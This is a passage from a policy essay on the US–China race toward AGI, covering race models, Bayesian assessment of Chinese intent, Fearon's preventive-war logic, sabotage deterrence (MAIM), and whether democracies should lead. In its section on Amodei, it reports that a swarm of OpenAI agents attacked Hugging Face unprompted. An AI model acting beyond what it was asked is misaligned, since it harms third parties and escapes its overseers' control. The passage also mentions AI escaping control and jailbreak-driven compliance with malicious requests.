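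1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss. A score 0.1 higher than the rival's wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 73% at m = 10, and as m grows without limit the model turns back into the 2013 one.

A less decisive race is usually safer because cutting corners gives a smaller advantage. If neither state knows even its own capability, and enmity and μ are both 1, the formula puts the risk of disaster at 42% when decisiveness (m) is 10, 31% when it is 5 and zero when it is 2, compared with 50% in the 2013 model.

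Ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, in which each state knows only its own capability. Making every state's capability public can help or hurt, depending on what the states learn. Solving the model at m = 5 and full enmity gives a 60% risk if two states find that they are exactly level, 47% if they are half the full range apart, and 17% if they are as far apart as possible. Level rivals cut safety deeply because a small advantage may settle the race. In one of the paper's simulations (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

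Disclosure therefore helps most early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, or when one side is far behind. It does the most harm late in a close race. Nobody has measured m for AGI, but the paper warns that hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the danger, because a government that thinks the race is decisive will cut safety even if it is wrong.

A wide gap may also do less to reduce risk when the rivals are bitter enemies. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that when the two sides are only moderately hostile, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

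The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but AI developers run dangerous tests well before anyone has won. In the paper's version where the loser's tests count as much as the winner's, safety effort falls by half when enmity is total and the states have no information, because each state's own care protects it less.

The paper illustrates its results with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans that they could not catch up. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper suggests that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the American force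 grew to more than 1,000 in the four years after 1961, so the false belief explains the start of the build-up better than its size. Accurate information can also start a race. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 was a true and public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and it set off the space race.

### Is China racing to AGI?

People dispute whether the Chinese government has made reaching AGI first a national goal and is committing resources to it. Tests can show roughly how far behind Chinese models are, but not what the government wants.

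China's plans give that claim little support. The 2017 national AI plan set the goal of world leadership by 2030, which alarmed Washington. But the AI+ Initiative, the country's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to spread AI through industry to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) calls that plan a central orienting document for policy through 2030, so the phrase matters, but "explore" is a weak commitment.

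Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that China's AI industry talks less about AGI than America's and competes more on efficiency and adoption, but it names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, thinks AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world.

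American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Brookings puts the announced AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, cites a report of Alibaba raising its spending above an earlier plan of $50 billion. This gap is stronger evidence of China's means than of its aims, because a government that badly wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips would also be spending less than the Americans.

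How the state uses the chips it has is better evidence. A government short of chips and in a hurry would have a strong reason to move them from companies making shopping assistants to one or two projects, but Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise computing power. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in September 2025, likewise saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They judged that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon.

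A year later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still concluded that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but warned that the United States could provoke it into doing so. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese interest in AI that improves itself, which many in San Francisco think will settle the race, and reports that China is "not close". Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* reports that Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20%. But a company that wants more chips or money from its government has a reason to sound pessimistic.

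These five analyses may all be right, but an analyst should not count them as five independent sources. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper that much of the Transformer article relies on, and Chan is one of that article's experts. The October 2026 paper shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which had already argued that no such race was under way.

### The same questions about the United States

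American officials talk about a race far more openly. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

American officials have changed what they mean by winning. Some of President Biden's senior officials worried that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, and they restricted chip exports partly for that reason. In the Trump administration, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, victory meant a world that runs on American technology. An official who fears Chinese AGI wants to withhold chips from China, while one who wants market share may want to sell them there.

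If China's silence about AGI is evidence that its government is not racing to build it, then Krishnan's dismissal of AGI is evidence that the US government is not racing either. By that standard, the clearest race to AGI is among American companies, which say they want to build it and spend accordingly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reach the same conclusion. Chinese officials may find the distinction between the US government and American companies unconvincing, because they have to prepare for whatever those companies build, and because the president's statements in capital letters are easier to quote than an adviser's doubts.

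AI companies' statements about China need checking too. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

### The quarrel over race rhetoric

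Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if there is no race, because it makes cooperation and careful debate harder and can bring a race about. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), writing that the US–China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Stronger versions of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West, often from people who gain investment or lighter regulation from them.

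There is good evidence that companies and politicians use the race in this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a proposed ten-year ban on American states regulating AI. Supporters warned that without it, the country would lose to China. The House passed the ban, but it did not become law. There is also a little evidence that talk of a race does harm in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. This is one remark from an unnamed person, but it is what the spiral model predicts.

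The race may still be real, since people can profit from a true claim. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. RAND also treats the race between the superpowers as real.

Hardly anyone denies that China and the United States compete over AI in general. Part of the disagreement is over the word "race". Writers in Lawfare object that a race has a finish line and AI competition has none, and that rivals copy the leader so quickly that racing ahead speeds them up. This is an argument against racing, but two governments could ignore it and race anyway.

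The critics and the believers also agree that China could start racing to AGI. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known advocates of an American sprint, expects the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up to AGI" when the technology becomes impressive enough. Rendall and colleagues fear that American racing will prompt China to race. If Aschenbrenner is right, large changes in Chinese policy should follow leaps in AI capabilities in any country, whereas if Rendall and colleagues are right, they should follow American threats and restrictions. Such leaps often coincide with American threats and restrictions, so a few cases will not show which view is correct.

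### Checking a belief

Checking what a rival believes starts with reading its documents in the original language. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An American who reads "general artificial intelligence" in the Five-Year Plan may think of a machine that changes history, while a Chinese official may mean software with many uses. Readers can't tell which is meant from the term alone, because company heads who do want to build AGI also use it.

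The speaker and the intended audience also matter. A national plan sets out what officials should fund, while a chief executive's speech may be meant for investors. Nvidia, which calls export controls "misguided", sells the chips they restrict. If an analyst attributes all such statements to "China" or "America", each country's position will seem contradictory.

The next step is to list several explanations and ask how well each fits the evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed this into a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Its main rule is to look for evidence that some explanations cannot easily account for, because evidence that fits all of them doesn't help choose between them. The ratings below are rough judgements of how well three possible aims of the Chinese government fit the evidence.

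| Evidence | Racing to AGI now | Wants growth and control | Keeps close, ready to sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy investment in AI | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Company heads talk of AGI | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| AI+ plan omits AGI | Possible | Expected | Expected |
| Computing power not pooled | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |

Only the last row of the table is substantial evidence against the aim of racing now, and no row helps distinguish the other two aims. Those two call for different American policies, because a government that is ready to sprint might do so as soon as it saw the Americans sprinting. Signs of preparation would help tell them apart, such as data centres built well beyond commercial demand or a legal power to requisition chips.

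Some evidence should change an analyst's estimate only slightly. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 50% chance that China was racing before the Bank of China announced its plan to invest one trillion yuan in AI. The analyst puts the chance of such a plan at 90% if China is racing and 60% if it is not, since a government that only wanted growth would probably fund AI as well. Out of 100 equally likely cases, China is racing in 50, and 45 of those include the plan. It is not racing in the other 50, and 30 of those include the plan. China is therefore racing in 45 of the 75 cases that include the plan, so the analyst should raise the estimate from 50% to 60%.

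Three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would raise the estimate to 77%. Three announcements that follow from one government decision are closer to a single piece of evidence and should leave the estimate near 60%. An order to pool the country's chips would be far more informative. If the probability of such an order is 0.5 when China is racing and 0.05 when it is not, seeing one would raise the analyst's estimate from 50% to 91%, and not seeing one would lower it from 50% to 34%.

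Whether a government should change policy when its estimate of the probability that China is racing rises from 50% to 60% depends on how much harm each mistake would do. At 50%, firmness is the better choice if reassuring a racing China would do more harm than provoking one that is not racing. At 60%, firmness is better if reassuring a racing China would do more than two-thirds as much harm as provoking one that is not. A government should keep its existing policy if it thinks the harm from mistaken reassurance is either well below two-thirds of the harm from mistaken provocation or well above the harm from mistaken provocation.

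### Where the checks fail

Secrecy weakens the most useful test. If a racing China would hide the pooling of its chips four times out of five, the chance of seeing it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and not seeing it lowers the analyst's estimate that China is racing only from 50% to 49%. Such concealment is plausible. South Africa began a secret nuclear weapons programme in 1971 and built several bombs before giving them up around 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that because the programme was secret, the outside world did not realise how far it had got.

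A halt in publication can reveal secret work, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. If Chinese companies that now publish their models suddenly kept the best ones back, it would be worth asking why, though the reason might be commercial, as it largely is for American companies.

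Deception is harder to handle because it creates false evidence as well as hiding real evidence. Khrushchev could boast with no effort, and the Americans saw his boasts as confirmation of what they already feared. An analyst can give more weight to acts that would be expensive to fake, such as building power plants or ordering chips, though these are better evidence of capacity than of intent.

The hardest problem to fix is that analysts assume the rival thinks as they do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, told Transformer that American policymakers risk working from an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's priorities. The arithmetic cannot correct this assumption, because the 0.9 and the 0.6 come from the analyst's own idea of what a racing government would do. Analysts can also err in the other direction by assuming that a party that has treated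 AI as a tool for growth will keep doing so whatever AI becomes.

Analysts can expose such assumptions by trying the test on their own country. Competing companies own most of the computing power behind American AI, and the government has not pooled it. An analyst in Beijing using the test would conclude that the United States is not racing. Anyone using the test assumes that a race to AGI would look like the Manhattan Project, and could just as easily miss a Chinese race run by companies.

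## What a state may do when its rival is about to win

Suppose a government concludes from the evidence that its rival will have AGI within a year or two, well before it does. It can speed up its own project, try to negotiate, or try to sabotage the rival's project. Attacking another great power could easily do the attacker more harm than good. But states have started ruinous wars before, often because they feared how powerful a rival would become.

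### Why states fight when both would rather not

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the standard account, asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it and would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 40 to each on average. Both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40, and they know this beforehand. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from settling, not just that one of them expected to gain by fighting.

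One possible obstacle is private information, because each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff or hide them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders had good intelligence on the Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved. The Russian government thought Japan would never dare to attack, and it refused to give way over Korea and Manchuria. Japan could not correct this mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A country with a secret advance in AI has the same difficulty, because rivals will doubt its claims, and proving them might help rivals copy the advance.

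Another obstacle is the commitment problem. Both sides would accept a certain deal, but at least one will later have a reason to break it, and no world government can enforce it. A state that expects to grow much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength.

Fearon also considers indivisible stakes, such as which prince gets a throne. He finds this explanation the least convincing, because states can usually trade other things, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further. If two states each have an even chance of winning a prize by war, they could toss a coin for it and save the cost of fighting. What stops them is that the loser of the toss might refuse to hand over the prize, which is a commitment problem again. A decisive strategic advantage looks like a perfect example of an indivisible prize, since only one state can hold it. If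 Powell is right, the real difficulty is that its holder could not promise the others anything they would believe. (Some people treat certain stakes as sacred and would refuse the coin toss as well, which his argument does not cover.)

### A promise that a rising state cannot make

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how a commitment problem can lead to a preventive war, which a state starts because it would rather fight now than be weaker later. Two states divide something worth 1 in every round, forever. One state is about to decline. Its share is p1, which is also its chance of winning a war now. Its share will fall to p2 after its rival grows stronger. It values each round at d times the round before. A war would settle the division permanently and reduce the declining state's payoff by c in every round.

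If it attacks, it expects p1 − c in every round, which adds up to (p1 − c)/(1 − d). If it keeps the peace, the most the rival can offer is everything in the first round, worth 1. After that it gets p2 per round. It therefore attacks if

(p1 − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d·p2/(1 − d)

In an invented example, the state's present share is 0.5, the cost of war is 0.1, the discount factor d is 0.9 and the state's later share is 0.1. War is worth 4.0 to the state and peace at most 1.9, so the state attacks even if the rival gives up everything in the first round. If the rival could guarantee the state a later share of 0.4, peace would be worth up to 4.6 and the state would not attack. The break-even later share is one third.

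Neither state in this example is greedy or mistaken about the other. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, as Fearon puts it. It may not even expect the rival to attack it one day. Fearon's own version of the example is harsher, because the stronger state leaves the weaker one only what it could get by fighting. With the same numbers, the weaker state would get nothing by fighting, and peace is worth at most 1 to it.

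Patience makes an attack more likely. With the other numbers unchanged, a government that values the next round at less than two thirds of the present one accepts the concession instead of attacking. Leaders who worry about their country's position in 50 years have more reason to attack than leaders who worry about the next election.

The speed of the decline also matters, because Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power are what prevent a peaceful deal. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls by only 0.05 per round. If it waits one round, fighting then has an expected value of 3.5. A full concession now followed by that option is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, which is more than the 4.0 from fighting at once. The rival can keep the peace with concessions in later rounds too, although it has to hand over 85% of the stakes in the first. So a government that expects AGI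 to arrive in one jump has more reason to attack than one that expects slow gains, even if both expect to end up equally weak.

Fearon applies this logic to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. He thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself. A state in decline does not always attack. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and knew that it would end, but did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it.

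*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before advanced AI arrives. Whether that is right depends largely on how much a country would lose by coming second in the race to AGI and by attacking its rival.

### Would AGI leave a nuclear power helpless?

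Fearon himself argues that AGI is unlikely to free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. His chapter appears in a 2025 collection that RAND published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The target state could make it harder with decoys, random movements and control systems cut off from outside networks. Even against a perfect missile shield, a state could deliver its weapons by some other means. Fearon points to North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny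 economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. A rival that used AGI to grow enormously rich could not change that.

In the worked example, nuclear weapons raise the declining state's later share, because a stronger rival cannot safely take what the weaker state would risk nuclear war to keep. They also raise the cost of attacking. Either a later share above one third or a war cost above 0.31 is enough to prevent the attack.

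Fearon's argument applies only to a state's survival and home territory. He accepts that AGI could help a state seize less vital territory, or help China disable American forces in the opening days of a war over Taiwan. He expects the larger danger to come from individuals and small groups who use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction or to spread distrust. He takes no position on AI systems that act on their own. Nuclear weapons cannot deter a system that has escaped control, so a government that expects its rival to lose control of AGI has a reason to attack that his argument doesn't remove.

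Leaders may also not believe him. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist and another contributor, argues that a leader who fears a disarming strike could attack to prevent it, even though such a strike may be a fantasy.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Two other chapters in the RAND collection give opposite advice about speed. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when no government knows what its rivals can do or how they will react. She thinks governments could form accurate expectations if progress were quick and visible, but admits that a state opening up alone may put itself at a disadvantage. She assumes that rivals can see test results and the scale of each other's training runs, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She also hopes that AGI will help prevent wars by showing leaders how a crisis might unfold.

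Kreps's argument is about private information, and greater openness would reduce that problem but not the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, preventive war happens when both sides agree about who is rising. Powell adds the case of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and went to war after it became confident that he was someone it was unwilling to satisfy. A government that knows exactly when its rival will have AGI also knows how long it has left to act.

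Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed of AI development is itself the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. He argues that companies are already cutting corners. Some used to hold models back for many months before release, while outside testing now typically lasts a few days to a few weeks. Governments had years during the Cold War to work out doctrines and ways of talking to each other, but AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months. A leader who thinks a rival is about to neutralise his nuclear weapons may strike on incomplete information. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people can step in.

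Powell's result about rapid shifts in power supports Brundage when governments expect AGI to be decisive. If they expect a more modest effect, an attack would prevent little, and Kreps's worry about misjudgement is more serious.

### Who might attack, and how to dissuade them

A RAND paper on preventive attack, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that such an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These beliefs match the conditions in the worked example, where the later share is low, the fall is sudden and the loss is permanent.

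The attacker could also be a state that already has AGI and wants to stop others from getting it. Mueller also warns against assuming that China would attack at all. It might prefer to let American companies work out how to build the technology, then copy them and use it better. An attack would then destroy the work it hoped to copy. His caution is worth remembering even though losing players in wargames sometimes attack.

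Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into defence, punishment and reassurance. Defence means hiding and hardening facilities, keeping spares and being able to rebuild. It costs money up front and can slow a country's own AI work, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Some attacks cost so little that a low chance of success may not deter anyone. In the worked example, lowering the cost of attacking from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the later share needed to keep the peace from 0.33 to 0.42.

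Threatening punishment looks cheaper for the United States, which already pays for forces meant to deter China. But a victim cannot easily punish a covert attack without knowing who did it, and few people would believe a threat to start a major war over one damaged data centre.

Reassurance directly raises the share a rival can expect later. Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state may have reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and that European powers once compensated each other for territorial gains on this principle. A rising AI power could transfer chips or models to its rival. The rival would trust these more than a promise of future restraint, provided the giver could not switch them off.

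But such gifts can create a new commitment problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and war followed. Washington could make the same objection to supplying China with advanced chips, since the chips would change the balance both sides were trying to settle.

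Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, look for a narrower agreement. Civilian and military AI are so alike and intermixed that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. This could prevent some false alarms, but it would do less to reassure a government that mainly fears AGI built in a civilian laboratory.

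Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the defensive approach further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to make the AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Their model is the Cold War, when strategic changes made the superpowers' nuclear rivalry more stable.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

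*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a competing proposal that depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. It calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a superintelligence project threatens its rivals' survival whether or not its builders keep control of it. In their view, rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a government that understands this will not start one. They think this standoff is already taking shape, and they expect that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation.

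Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come before the rival's project had hurt anyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore describes MAIM as "hyperactive", with a constant danger of pre-emptive action.

MAIM could nevertheless ease the commitment problem. A state that is sure it can still stop its rival next year doesn't need to attack this year. In the worked example, the ability to sabotage guarantees the state's later share.

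The guarantee fails if the state thinks it is losing this ability. *Against racing to AGI* prefers deterrence to a race, but warns that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. This makes it hard to support both MAIM and Frelinger and Mueller's plan, because a government that followed both would be protecting the same projects that MAIM needs to keep exposed. Attacking an AI industry may be pointless once it is resilient, but while the defences are being built, a rival can see its last good chance to attack disappearing.

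### Would the threat of sabotage work?

For a threat to deter a rival, the rival has to know what would trigger it. No government has said which AI project would justify sabotage, and companies train larger models all the time. Brundage suggests part of an answer when he discusses how to enforce safety rules. He argues that threatening force against a state that breaks well-defined standards is different from striking pre-emptively where no standards exist. Supporters of MAIM can reply that the superpowers never said exactly what would start a nuclear war, and that the uncertainty made both more careful. But neither superpower used nuclear weapons routinely, and a vague limit on AI training is harder to respect because every large developer may already be close to it.

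*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a world of threatened sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to stop it. Large data centres are hard to hide. But as Brundage points out, knowing where the chips are doesn't show who is using them or for what, and better algorithms can get more out of the same chips. Spies and inspectors could supply some of the missing information. However, AI may improve the surveillance that developers use to guard their own sites, and *Against racing to AGI* predicts that this would make covert sabotage harder.

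Damage to one site also might not end a project, because a developer can spread its work over several sites and keep copies of its models. The best counterargument is that the attacker may only need to cause a delay, since a country that is a year behind would gain a lot from setting its rival back by a year. But it would probably have to attack again, this time against a rival that had learned to hide and spread its work.

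*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. These show that governments do sabotage programmes they fear, but they are weaker evidence that sabotage can keep the peace between equals. The Allies were already at war with Germany. Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the states that attacked them, and North Korea built its bomb anyway.

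The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. *Against racing to AGI* replies that physical attacks would be a last resort, and that deterrence at least slows both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does. Governments could also build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Still, a country that discovers a covert attack on its computers may not know whether it is a limited warning or the start of a war. If the critics who say that sabotage cannot succeed without nuclear weapons are right, a state would have to either abandon its threat or cause a catastrophe by carrying it out.

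The more hostile a government is to its rival, the more likely it is to act on a false alarm. Suppose that stopping a real bid for superintelligence gains a government four times as much as attacking a harmless project by mistake would cost it. It should then attack once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the bid is real. If its estimates are accurate, up to four in five of the projects it attacks will be harmless. A less hostile government, for which the gain and the cost are equal, would wait until the chance was above 50%. A threat of sabotage is more believable from a more hostile government, which is also more likely to attack by mistake.

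## How much it matters whose political system gets there first

A government's hostility to a rival's AGI project depends largely on what it thinks the rival would do with AGI. One American official may expect permanent dictatorship everywhere if China gets AGI first, while another may expect only a richer and more overbearing China.

### The case for a democratic lead

The winner's political system matters most if AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage and the owner can keep that advantage permanently. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AGI would give such an advantage. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into one or two. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army while losing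 few of its own troops. If AI brings decades of military progress in a few years, a short lead could produce an equally one-sided result. In a passage that *Against racing to AGI* quotes, he concludes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

The second part of the case is lock-in, where one set of values or rulers becomes very hard to remove. Dictatorships have usually ended or softened because the ruler died, the soldiers stopped obeying, the economy failed or a foreign army invaded. Mao's death in 1976 opened the way to China's market reforms. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

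AI could close off most of these exits. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove that need. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. AI police would not refuse an order, and AI administrators could carry on a dead ruler's policies. If the regime also had a decisive strategic advantage, no foreign army could remove it.

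No government has had such tools, so there is no direct precedent for how long this kind of rule would last, but North Korea gives some idea. One family has ruled it since 1948 with much cruder methods, and the regime has survived its founder's death, a famine and the fall of the Soviet Union. But a dictator who hands his police and army to AI systems has to keep control of those systems forever, and one failure would end his rule and do much wider damage.

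Anthropic also argues that if Chinese and American models are close in ability, companies will be less careful and release new ones faster, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it thinks would also help in safety talks with China. As evidence that Chinese companies take fewer precautions, it reports that only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

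These figures show how easily people can misuse today's models, but they are weaker evidence about which country would keep control of AGI. Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises and would benefit from the tighter chip controls it recommends, so its claims are worth checking, though they aren't necessarily false.

### What Amodei proposes now

In October 2024 Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan at length in his critique, *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The coalition would protect its supply chain, develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, leaving its worst adversaries isolated and better off accepting the same deal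 than competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell. Two months later, in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) also urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI.

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to slow the improvement of their models because AI has begun to help build its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He wants outside evaluators working inside every leading company, limits on progress that companies in democracies agree among themselves, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

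He has not changed his mind about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party might lose control of their AI or, if they kept control, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still supports restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, as well as measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

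Amodei therefore now wants to use the American lead for safety work, whereas in 2024 he planned to build that lead by moving quickly. He writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but most published estimates put the lead at less than a year, so the rest of the time would have to come from slowing China down or from China's agreement. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect a slower America to lose the race misread Beijing's capabilities. If he is right, the US has more time for safety work than Amodei assumes.

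### The Chinese government's case

The Chinese government describes American dominance as the danger. In *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, a February 2023 report, its foreign ministry accuses the United States of interfering in other countries' politics, starting wars and using the dollar as a weapon. It also says Washington uses monopoly power and restrictions in technology to hold back other countries' development, citing Huawei as an example. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It also opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries.

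Amodei's 2024 plan openly proposes to isolate adversaries until they give up competing, which is close to what Beijing objects to. His 2026 essay did not change Beijing's reaction. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the new proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

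The complaint is partly accurate, because American chip controls do aim to slow Chinese AI. But China is asking for equality between governments, which would protect a state that censors its citizens as fully as one that doesn't, and Chinese citizens can't vote on the policy or campaign against it. China also promises never to seek hegemony, but a rising state cannot make that promise credible.

Leaders in Washington and Beijing may also fear different things. A Chinese party leader who believes an American coalition would end his party's rule has reason to treat an American victory as close to a catastrophe, even if most Chinese people would lose much less. In a crisis, Beijing's enmity would be that of the leaders making the decision.

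### A break-even rule

Either government can use the enmity scale from the 2013 race model (1 for its own safe win, 1 − e for a rival's, 0 for a catastrophe) to work out how much risk is worth taking to win. Let w be the chance of its own safe win and c the chance of catastrophe. In all other cases the rival wins safely, so the expected value is

w + (1 − e)(1 − w − c) = (1 − e) + ew − (1 − e)c

Suppose racing adds Δw to the chance of a safe win and Δc to the chance of catastrophe. The government gains eΔw and loses (1 − e)Δc. If racing does improve its chance of a safe win, racing pays only when

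Δc/Δw < e/(1 − e)

The table shows the most extra risk of catastrophe that a government should accept for 20 percentage points more chance of a safe win.

| Enmity (e) | Most extra risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 points |
| 0.25 | 6.7 points |
| 0.5 | 20 points |
| 0.75 | 60 points |
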